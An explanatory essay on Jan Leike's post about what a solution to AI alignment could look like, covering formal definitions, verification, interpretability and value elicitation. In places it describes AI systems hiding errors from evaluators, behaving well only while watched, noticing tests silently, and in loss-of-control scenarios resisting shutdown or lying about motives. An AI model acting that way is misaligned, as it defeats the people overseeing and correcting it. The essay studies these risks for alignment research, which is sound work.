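# Jan Leike's "What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?"

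## What did Leike mean by a solution to the alignment problem?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as the people it serves intend, including on tasks they cannot check. The system's principal is the person or group whose intentions it should follow. Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* on 27 September 2022. Most of the short post describes a solution that would keep working however capable AI systems become. Nobody has yet found such a solution.

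Leike came to the question from engineering, and he defines alignment as an engineer would. According to the Foresight Institute's *Jan Leike* page, he did early alignment work at DeepMind, then worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT at OpenAI, and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike splits performance into capability and alignment. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. A computer that restarts without saving your file could have saved it, so the failure is one of alignment. If a customer service agent doesn't answer your question, perhaps the agent doesn't know, or perhaps the employer has forbidden an answer, and you can't tell which from outside. Leike also lists promotional emails you never asked for. A reader commented below the post that systems like these are aligned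 with somebody else. That seems right, so any definition of alignment has to say whom the system should serve.

In 2022 the main alignment technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The technique worked well. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained this way, to an ordinary language model a hundred times its size. The extra training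 took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computation used to train the original GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot.

RLHF depends on someone being able to tell which answer is better. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, Leike pointed out that it trains a system to avoid the mistakes humans would find, whereas we want the system to avoid the mistakes it knows to be mistakes. These hardly differ for a two-paragraph email, but they may differ greatly for a codebase too large for anyone to read, and a system could learn to hide its errors instead of removing them. Leike's "hard problem of alignment" is how to align systems on tasks that humans find difficult to evaluate.

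In August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published OpenAI's alignment plan, in which they conceded that nobody knew a solution that would scale indefinitely. OpenAI would instead build an AI system that does alignment research faster and better than people can. A month later, Leike took up the question of what that system would do, in a post he says was prompted by a discussion with Andrew Trask, a researcher on privacy technology. Continuing the team's current work would not be enough, because the team was trying to build a better alignment researcher. At some point, a human or a machine has to work on aligning all future AI systems.

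### The two paths

Leike's post gives two ways to make sure that all future AI systems are aligned. On path A, staying ahead, alignment research always moves fast enough that the most capable systems of the day are sufficiently aligned and never overpower us. This requires people either to slow down capabilities research, which Leike expected to be "prohibitively difficult", or to devote enough computing power to automated alignment research to have techniques ready for each new generation of systems. Since he had more or less ruled out slowing down, path A as he saw it depends on having enough computing power and an automated researcher good enough to justify using it.

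Path B is the once-and-for-all solution. Somebody finds a method that scales indefinitely, and then "all we need to do" is get it implemented everywhere. The quotation marks are Leike's, and they suggest that this step would be hard.

B is attractive because path A never ends and has to succeed with every new generation of AI. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of turning out sufficiently aligned, independently of the others. The chance that all of the first fifty do is about 61%. Independence is unrealistic, since a good automated researcher in one generation should improve the odds for the next, and a subtly bad one should worsen them. But a method that must succeed repeatedly needs either extraordinary reliability or odds that keep improving.

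Leike wrote that, by default, the field would keep working on A until it discovered B, though he did not know whether B, or even A, was possible. He said more about the handover the following year, in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The first automated researchers, at roughly human level, would work out how to align the next, more capable version of themselves rather than start on the final problem. That version would then do the same for its successor, and so on. For superintelligence, Leike wanted much more confidence than experiments can give. He hoped for some formal verification, or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but added, "I don't really know what that would look like."

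### Four parts and one theorem

Path B has four parts:

1. a formal theory of alignment
2. an adequate process for value elicitation, meaning a way to find out what people value and combine their answers into something an AI system can learn from
3. techniques for training systems that are fully aligned
4. tools for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every allowed input

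Leike's description of the fourth part connects these research areas in a single mathematical statement. He gives no notation, but we can write S for the AI system and V for the values. The theory defines a predicate, Aligned(S, V), which is either true or false for any system and any values. Elicitation supplies V, training supplies S, and verification then proves that Aligned(S, V) is true.

A toy case shows the machinery working. An assistant books one meeting a week for Ana, Ben and Chloe. There are five possible slots, one each weekday morning, and each person marks each slot as free or busy, so the assistant can face 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different calendars. For each it picks a slot or reports that there will be no meeting. V is a score for every option on every calendar. The three have talked it over and agreed that a slot when everyone is free beats no meeting, and that no meeting beats double-booking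 anybody. Among the free slots earlier is better, except that Monday comes last, because Chloe has the school run and arrives frazzled. One reasonable definition is then:

Aligned(S, V) is true if and only if, for every calendar x and every option a, V(x, S(x)) ≥ V(x, a).

In words, the assistant never picks an option when V ranks another higher. A laptop can check all 32,768 calendars in moments, and finding no exception would prove that this holds for all of them.

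Without the theory, the laptop would have nothing to check. It is unclear whether the assistant is aligned if it picks the best slot on 99% of calendars, or if it always finds a good slot because it has been writing to Ben's dentist to move his appointments. The definition above doesn't cover the messages to the dentist, since it depends only on which slot the assistant chose. These problems give some sense of why Leike wasn't sure how to approach a definition for systems that can do almost anything.

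If nobody elicits the values, the programmer has to guess them. A programmer who never spoke to Chloe would probably assume that earlier is always better. The proof would still go through, and the assistant would provably book the one morning Chloe would like to avoid. Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses both terms in its glossary. Verification means answering "did I build the system right?", and validation means answering "did I build the right system?" A proof of Aligned(S, V) answers the first question but can't answer the second, which depends on whether V is what people value and whether the definition captures what they mean by alignment.

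Without training techniques, the laptop prints out a calendar on which the assistant double-books Ben, which shows that the assistant is misaligned, but nobody knows how to get a better one. A programmer could write the rule by hand for a task this small, but nobody can write a large language model that way. The theory would also help with training. With a formal definition, Leike suggests, one could in principle search automatically for algorithms that make progress by that definition, and an automated researcher wouldn't have to stick to techniques a human might have thought of. In 2022 his team was working on training without such a definition. They used rules of thumb such as "evaluation is easier than generation", and aimed only for a system aligned well enough to help with research. He called this "quite unsatisfactory", though he thought the progress was real.

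That leaves verification, without which the three friends can only test the assistant. Suppose they try 500 calendars picked at random and every booking is right. If the assistant goes wrong on exactly one of the 32,768 possible calendars, the test had about a 98.5% chance of missing it. That hardly matters for a meeting, but it could for a very capable system, whose failures also might not fall at random. Leike told Wiblin that the job is to distinguish a system that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are looking, and the two look exactly the same under observation.

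The toy example makes path B look easier than it is in two ways. First, no one could list all the possible inputs of a real language model, so a proof would need a cleverer method than checking each case. Second, Ana can easily tell whether a booking is good, whereas a theory adequate for path B would have to solve the hard problem of defining alignment on tasks the principal doesn't understand.

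Leike thought the theory and the verification were probably the hardest parts. He called verification "definitely very hard", but his uncertainty about the theory spanned "many more orders of magnitude". A plausible reason is that verification had already had some success on small networks, which gave a sense of how much work remained. The theory had no comparable results, so it might need only one good idea or might be out of reach.

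Most people who claim that alignment research isn't making meaningful progress, as Leike understood them, point to the lack of progress on the theory. If he is right, they and their opponents may agree that RLHF was getting better and that nobody had a definition of alignment, but disagree about how much better RLHF is worth without one. Leike expected most of the work on path B to be feasible only with significant automation, so its four parts describe work more for automated systems than for human researchers.

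### A weaker standard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith deliberately sets a lower bar for a solution in an essay from early 2025. He starts from the outcome to avoid, a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, such as resisting shutdown or lying about their motives, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet. To solve the alignment problem, you have to avoid that outcome and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at basically any cognitive task. You also have to have built superintelligent agents and be able to draw out their main beneficial abilities safely. Carlsmith says you have "avoided" the problem if you never build such agents, and "handled" it if you build them but can use them safely only for, say, mathematics.

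The definition doesn't specify where the safety must come from. It could come from the AI's motives, from limits on what the AI can do, or from a mixture of the two.

Carlsmith rejects several stricter standards as definitions of success. "Safety at all scales" would mean being able to safely build even the most powerful AI that is physically possible. "Permanent safety" would mean never losing control. "Complete alignment" would mean AI that fully shares the values we would hold after ideal reflection. Path B requires safety at all scales, since its solution scales indefinitely. If everyone implemented that solution, something close to permanent safety should follow. It is hard to say how close Leike's "fully aligned" comes to complete alignment, because Leike himself said nobody knew exactly what the phrase meant.

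Carlsmith's main argument against planning for all scales is that humans shouldn't try to foresee every difficulty now, because the first safe superintelligence could help with the next one. If it tried its hardest and still couldn't find a way to go further safely, humans wouldn't have found one either. This is Leike's case for an automated researcher, applied to superintelligence. It uses a weaker sense of "solved" than most people would expect. Carlsmith acknowledges that humans could solve the problem in this sense and still lose control soon afterwards, because a rogue AI was already loose or a less careful competitor had more power.

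If a laboratory's superintelligent system does what the staff ask year after year, but nothing about the system has been proved, the laboratory has solved alignment by Carlsmith's definition. By Leike's definition, it has completed one round of path A, and its next system could still go wrong. The choice of definition also determines what counts as urgent. The missing theory is a central gap in the field for anyone who means path B, but on Carlsmith's view humans may never need to fill it themselves.

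Leike's own working target is lower than a theorem or Carlsmith's bar, which requires a superintelligent agent. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but also that the hard problem remains unsolved. Both can be true because his team now aims to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than to align superintelligence directly. Most of his evidence for optimism comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. These audits can show that models behave better than they did a year earlier, but not whether anyone can write down Aligned(S, V).

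## Could anyone state and prove that an AI system is aligned?

Before anyone can prove Aligned(S, V) for a language model, somebody has to define the predicate. Leike wanted a definition that researchers would generally agree with and that was precise enough for a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, to determine whether a given system meets it. The meeting assistant's definition was precise, but few researchers would accept it, because an assistant that meddles with Ben's dentist can satisfy it.

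### What the definition has to cover

*What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* lists what a formal theory must handle, and the hardest item is probably tasks the principal can't understand. Ana can score a meeting slot but not two designs for a new drug, so V has no entry for the designs unless the theory supplies some other link between what Ana wants and which design is better.

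People's preferences can also be inconsistent. If Ben prefers Tuesday to Wednesday, Wednesday to Thursday, and Thursday to Tuesday, no scores can represent these preferences, because Tuesday would need a higher score than itself. Nobody can then apply the toy definition, so it is neither true nor false.

The theory should extend to many principals and many AI systems, and it has to answer or avoid the question of what counts as an agent. A current assistant may consist of a model, a file of notes, a search tool and a dozen copies of the model working in parallel, and it isn't obvious which of these S refers to. The month before Leike's post, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Agents* that agents are, roughly, systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. This definition helps identify the agent, but it doesn't help decide what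 the agent should do.

Leike also wanted the theory to cover what he called "weird problems". Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what already follows from what you know, such as whether some 300-digit number is prime. Embedded agency means the system is part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a complete model of that world, and its actions may change its own code. Inner misalignment occurs when a network learns a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, but both goals lead to the same behaviour during training. Leike wanted the theory to capture robustness when inputs arrive at random, too.

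### A game with a hidden reward

Leike thought the closest existing work was probably cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game for a human and a robot that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper of the same name. In each round, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. They then receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the human cares about. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

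In the meeting example, θ would include Chloe's dislike of Mondays. The assistant does well only if she gets a good slot, so it gains by asking her or by noticing that she keeps moving Monday meetings. Chloe also has a reason to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a human who demonstrates the task as though acting alone may not be playing the best strategy, because a more informative action can lead to a better overall result even if it earns less immediate reward.

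One could therefore call a system aligned if its strategy belongs to a best pair, and that is either true or false. Leike said the work fails most of his desiderata. The game assumes that Ana knows θ and sees the same state as the assistant, so the hard problem of tasks she can't evaluate doesn't arise. It also assumes that the assistant models her behavior correctly. If she is biased and the assistant treats her as rational, it will learn the wrong θ and pursue it. The game leaves out embedded agency because both players stand outside the world they act on.

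The definition rules out inner misalignment, because a network with the wrong goal would play a worse strategy somewhere in the game, but it doesn't help anyone notice the problem beforehand. The criterion is also an average, so a system that fails terribly on one input in a billion may score almost as well as one that never fails.

Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the game to several humans and found that people can gain by misreporting what they want, a familiar problem in voting theory. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) worked on reducing the computation needed to find a good strategy. They trained an assistant to help people build in the block-building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is real progress on the computation, but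 a person can tell whether a Minecraft house is right by looking at it.

### The size of the theorem

Even if somebody found a good definition of alignment, the theorem would have to include the model itself, so Leike estimated that it would take at least 175 GB for a model the size of GPT-3. That allows one byte for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, which is common, the figure doubles to 350 GB, an awkward size that still fits on a hard disk.

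The inputs are a much bigger problem. GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens, or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. That makes 50,257²⁰⁴⁸ full-length inputs, or about 10⁹⁶²⁸, close to the 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in Leike's post. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶. Some current models accept a million tokens, which would raise the exponent to about 4.7 million with the same vocabulary.

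Most of these inputs are random noise that no user would type, but a proof has to cover the edge cases too. One could restrict the theorem to sensible inputs, but would then have to define "sensible", and an attacker would look for inputs just outside that definition.

### When the specification is also a network

A faster computer wouldn't help with the specification. Nobody could write out V by hand for a system that can do almost anything, so Leike expected that the proof would have to use a learned specification V̂, which might be another neural network and would itself be faulty. The theorem would then be that the system never picks an option when V̂ ranks another higher.

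How much is that worth? If V̂ is within ε of the true V for every input and every option, then for any alternative a

V(x, S(x)) ≥ V̂(x, S(x)) − ε ≥ V̂(x, a) − ε ≥ V(x, a) − 2ε.

The system's choice is never more than 2ε worse than the best one. This would be an excellent result, but it requires a limit on V̂'s error everywhere, and people can check V̂ against their own judgement only on examples they have looked at and understood. Suppose V̂ wrongly gives its top score to a double booking on one of the 32,768 calendars. An assistant that provably maximises V̂ is then certain to make that double booking, while one that maximises V̂ less reliably might not.

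### What verifiers can prove now

Verification researchers today prove much smaller statements. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the problem as proving that for every input x in a permitted set, the network's output f(x) has some property. For an image classifier, the set usually contains every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and the property is that the label stays correct. Even for networks that use the simple ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast in every case.

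The leading tools carry bounds through the network instead of checking inputs one at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. Adding those two ranges gives −4 to 4 for y₁ + y₂. But y₁ + y₂ is just 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The CROWN method finds this narrower range because it tracks how each quantity depends on the original inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller regions and tries again, which can take exponentially long. In practice the limit is often memory, because standard implementations must fit the weights and the bounding matrices on a single chip.

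These tools compete every year. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. A two-person team from Stony Brook University came second with Vibecheck, which they made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

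The networks are still small. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, and it became a benchmark in 2022, the year of Leike's post. One benchmark is devoted to transformers, the architecture behind language models. It uses two image models with at most 76,000 parameters, after its designers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification easier. Most of the problems also cover only small disturbances around an example or part of the input space. The cersyve benchmark does require tools to prove that a safety property of a control system holds in every state, but its networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

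The tools also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied verification to a real language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They believe this is the first reported end-to-end verification at that size. They certify what happens when the numbers that represent the input words shift by only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no other sentence. Their results across several layers also rely on an error estimate from samples, with a safety margin, so I hesitate to call those results proofs.

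With a version of GPT-2 nearly three times as large, their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable.

### Proofs from understanding the network

Leike suspected that verification might look more like interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers would understand every neuron, then use that knowledge to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a tiny transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained 151 versions to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the versions were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each version gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below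 it, and copies what it attends to.

Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof by splitting the network into its three paths and using the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average. An even shorter proof, at 2²¹ operations, guaranteed only 70.2%, and some others of about that length guaranteed almost nothing.

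The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out causes the largest possible error. If a hundred parts of a network each add an error of plus or minus one, random errors would typically total about ten, but a proof has to allow for a hundred. Gross and colleagues found that such worst cases compound quickly from one component to the next in a model with one layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers.

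Even so, proofs of this kind give researchers a way to grade explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a faithful explanation should yield a tighter guarantee from a more efficient proof. Interpretability could use such a test. For example, earlier researchers had labelled two attention heads in GPT-2 as both spotting repeated words. Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its focus under tiny disturbances in every case, but they could certify this for the other in only 1.7% of cases.

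Two leading teams have stopped making a complete explanation of a model's mechanisms their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had found a complete explanation difficult to reach, and now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also changed priorities because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it needs ways to catch misbehaviour that never appears in the text. The change is therefore weaker evidence against Leike's hope than it looks, though it does mean fewer people are working towards it.

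Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this helped them find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention the test. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. An investigator can therefore follow up on a description but can't use it as a step in a proof.

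Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are far more hopeful about neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. According to a reply by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, they also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. The reply also points out that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

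This is the most encouraging recent result for anyone who hopes to understand every neuron. But 2.9% could be a lot for a proof, because it is an average, and the rare behaviour that matters most for safety might depend on exactly the activations that barely affect that average.

### Estimating rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives up on proof but still wants to learn about behaviour that no test has produced. One of its researchers describes a plan to watch a model during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use the record to estimate from the weights how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small.

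ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates this by estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's method starts by assuming that both scores are equally common and that one number tells you nothing about another. The numbers you haven't checked are therefore still expected to average zero, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, which is much closer to the true average.

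The estimate is closer because its assumptions are good, and they may not be good for a trained network. ARC is betting that whenever a simple estimate goes badly wrong, some structure explains why, and that researchers can feed this structure back into the estimator. So far ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks, on average over random weights. Trained weights aren't random, and the researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial structured problem. ARC has given up on proof but still needs a definition of good and bad outcomes, in the form of a mathematical function that scores them. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

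### Guaranteed safe AI

Another option is to prove something narrower than alignment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check it.

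The case for this is that tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out, and that a safety specification can be much simpler than human values. You don't need a theory of what people care about to require that an insulin pump never exceeds a certain dose. The verification competition has a long-standing benchmark of this type, in which 45 small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its ten properties concern only five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation. A powerful AI system could also write a small controller and a proof that the controller is safe, so the proof wouldn't have to cover a giant network. People would then have to trust only the specification, the world model and the proof checker.

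Andrew Dickson (2024) objected, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof about a model of the world is not a proof about the world. To guarantee that a laboratory machine never makes a dangerous molecule, for example, you would need to know what every molecule does in a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to a world model, and they allow for uncertainty about that model. Their reply is fair for aircraft and perhaps for insulin pumps, but it is less convincing for a system that talks to people all day, because specifying every harm a conversation can do may be nearly as hard as writing V. Even a perfect safety certificate falls short of what Leike meant by alignment, since a pump that never delivers insulin would meet the dose limit.

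### AI-written proofs

AI systems can now do much of the work of proving whatever statement of alignment people settle on. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer both this proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

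This is very encouraging for Leike's fourth part. People can trust a proof that no human could read, and this one shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days. New theorems can also replace some of the assumptions that estimators need. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the even and odd counts in ARC's example stay almost as balanced as heads and tails in fair coin tosses. But an alignment proof would have to be much larger. At 50 characters a line, the 17 million lines come to less than a gigabyte, while Leike allowed 175 GB just to state the alignment theorem.

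Mathematicians also had good reason to expect that the Riemann hypothesis, if true, was true for a reason that somebody could find. But a trained network might behave well on every input only because millions of small errors happen to cancel. In that case, there may be no proof much shorter than checking every input. ARC is betting that this doesn't happen, but nobody knows whether it's right.

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians agree on what it means. There is no such statement for alignment. An AI system could propose a definition and prove many things about it, but people would still have to decide whether the definition captures what they mean by alignment.

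## Whose values should the system follow, and how would they be collected?

Even if everyone accepted the same definition of alignment, it would not specify V. Ana, Ben and Chloe settled theirs by talking it over. The users of a global chatbot can't do that, and they disagree about much more than those three did.

*What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* describes how OpenAI collected people's values in 2022, a process Leike called "just slightly better than the laziest thing we could do". The company hired people on the internet to rank its models' responses. On sensitive topics, such as toxic language, it also gave some raters more weight based on their demographics. For example, if 10% of raters are over 60 but 25% of the population is, each of their ratings gets a weight of 2.5. This corrects for the shortage of older raters, but older people who rate chatbot answers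 for money may still not be typical of their age group.

Models trained with RLHF seem to reflect some groups' opinions more than others'. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that such models shifted towards the views of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less.

### Nine requirements

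Leike listed nine things he would want from an acceptable process:

- inclusivity: people of every culture, language, income and age have meaningful input, and views that matter a great deal to a minority count
- fairness: elites and individuals get no special favour
- representation: everyone has equal power over the outcome, including over how to trade off conflicting values
- incentive-alignment: no technology company runs the process, and no single country houses it
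- legitimacy: the process works within existing rules and institutions
- adaptability: the values can change, so that nobody locks in the morality of the early 21st century
- transparency: anyone can look at the process and see how it works
- simplicity: most people can understand it well
- practicality: it doesn't take decades to set up, in case AI progresses fast

Some of these goals conflict. If 3% of people care intensely about how a chatbot discusses their religion and everyone else cares slightly, equal votes will override the 3%, while giving them extra votes would make power unequal. Independence is also hard to reconcile with legitimacy, because most institutions with the authority to make binding decisions belong to a single country. A process that includes speakers of every language and people without internet access will probably be slow.

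As a test, Leike asked what process everyone could agree to "if we didn't know where and when on Earth we are born". The philosopher John Rawls made this "veil of ignorance" famous as a way to think about justice. The test rules out an English-only survey, since most people grow up speaking another language. Not knowing when we are born is harder to account for, because people born next century can't vote now and would want the power to revise whatever we choose. But the test doesn't single out one process, since a cautious person might insist on strong protection for minorities, while someone more willing to take risks might accept majority rule.

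### Arrow's theorem

Leike conceded that no process may be able to satisfy the whole list, and compared the difficulty to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow studied rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of individual rankings:

1. The group's ranking is complete and consistent.
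2. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
3. The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
4. There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about mixing two medicines, and it can answer in full (A), answer with a warning to see a pharmacist (B), or refuse (C). Ana ranks them A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A. Chloe ranks them C, A, B, because she thinks warnings only give people false comfort. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and no V can match them, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

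The friends could break the circle by voting in rounds. If they first vote between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with C against A, B wins. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the result, so it matters whether a company runs the process.

Leike replies that voting is still meaningful despite Arrow's result. I think that's mostly right. Arrow showed that every rule fails for some set of rankings, but people may not have those rankings. If Chloe's second choice were the warning, B would beat both alternatives. More generally, majority preferences don't form a cycle when the options lie on a line, say from permissive to strict, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, so a process can avoid it by asking how strongly people feel, though people may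 then exaggerate.

The reply is weaker for a once-and-for-all solution. A country can live with a somewhat arbitrary election result because it will hold another election, but when a system is trained once on V, V stays fixed unless somebody builds in a way to revise it.

### Simulating a deliberation

*A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, March 2023) makes a more concrete suggestion, which Leike presented as his own idea and not OpenAI's plan. It deals with choices that affect all users, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion, and leaves aside how to align an assistant with its own user. The proposal draws on deliberative democracy, in which a small group of randomly chosen people, called a mini-public, studies a question, debates it and reaches a decision. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody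 can run one for each of the millions of value questions that come up in training. Leike wanted a language model to approximate the decisions that mini-publics would reach on the remaining questions.

Developers would first collect value questions, including hard cases under a company's content policy. They would then hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions and record the deliberations. Each participant would write a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views, since people in the same demographic group often disagree. AI assistants would gather facts and suggest compromises, but the participants would make the value judgements.

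Next, developers would train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background. Leike thought the best measure of success was whether a simulated group reached the same decision as a real one, though checking this also takes the most resources. Finally, copies of the model with different backgrounds would debate each new question, and some rule would combine their views.

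One option is quadratic voting, in which a voter spends n² credits to cast n votes on a question. With 100 credits, you could cast one vote on each of 100 questions, or ten votes on the one you care about most. Four people who each cast ten votes on a question can outvote 39 who each cast one. Real voters could secretly trade votes, but developers can stop simulated voters from doing so.

Leike imagined that ChatGPT users who object to an answer could press a button beside it to start a simulated group debate, which they could read or join. If the group sided with the user, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

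Leike also graded the proposal on his own list of criteria. It does well on inclusivity, since it can simulate people from groups too small to recruit, and on adaptability, since developers can repeat the recordings as views change. It does badly on direct representation, because the few people in the recordings have far more influence than anyone else. Independence depends on who builds it. Leike graded simplicity generously, noting that a small team could build the system, although his original standard was that most people could understand it.

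### Attempts so far

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran the most complete experiment. It adapted Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on a written list of principles, or constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 US adults to write the principles on Polis, a platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

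To choose among these, the researchers sorted voters into two groups by how similar their opinions were, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. This stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

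Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and scored about the same on language and maths. Raters judged it slightly less harmless, by a margin that implies they would pick Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. Both models still reflected liberal opinions better than conservative ones, so a representative sample didn't remove the political tilt. Public input clearly changed the model, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution.

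The project does well on transparency and practicality but falls short on inclusivity, since it covered one country and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. It also wasn't independent, because the researchers, several of them at Anthropic, moderated, merged and reworded the statements. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the method offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election in which the candidates are values and several can win.

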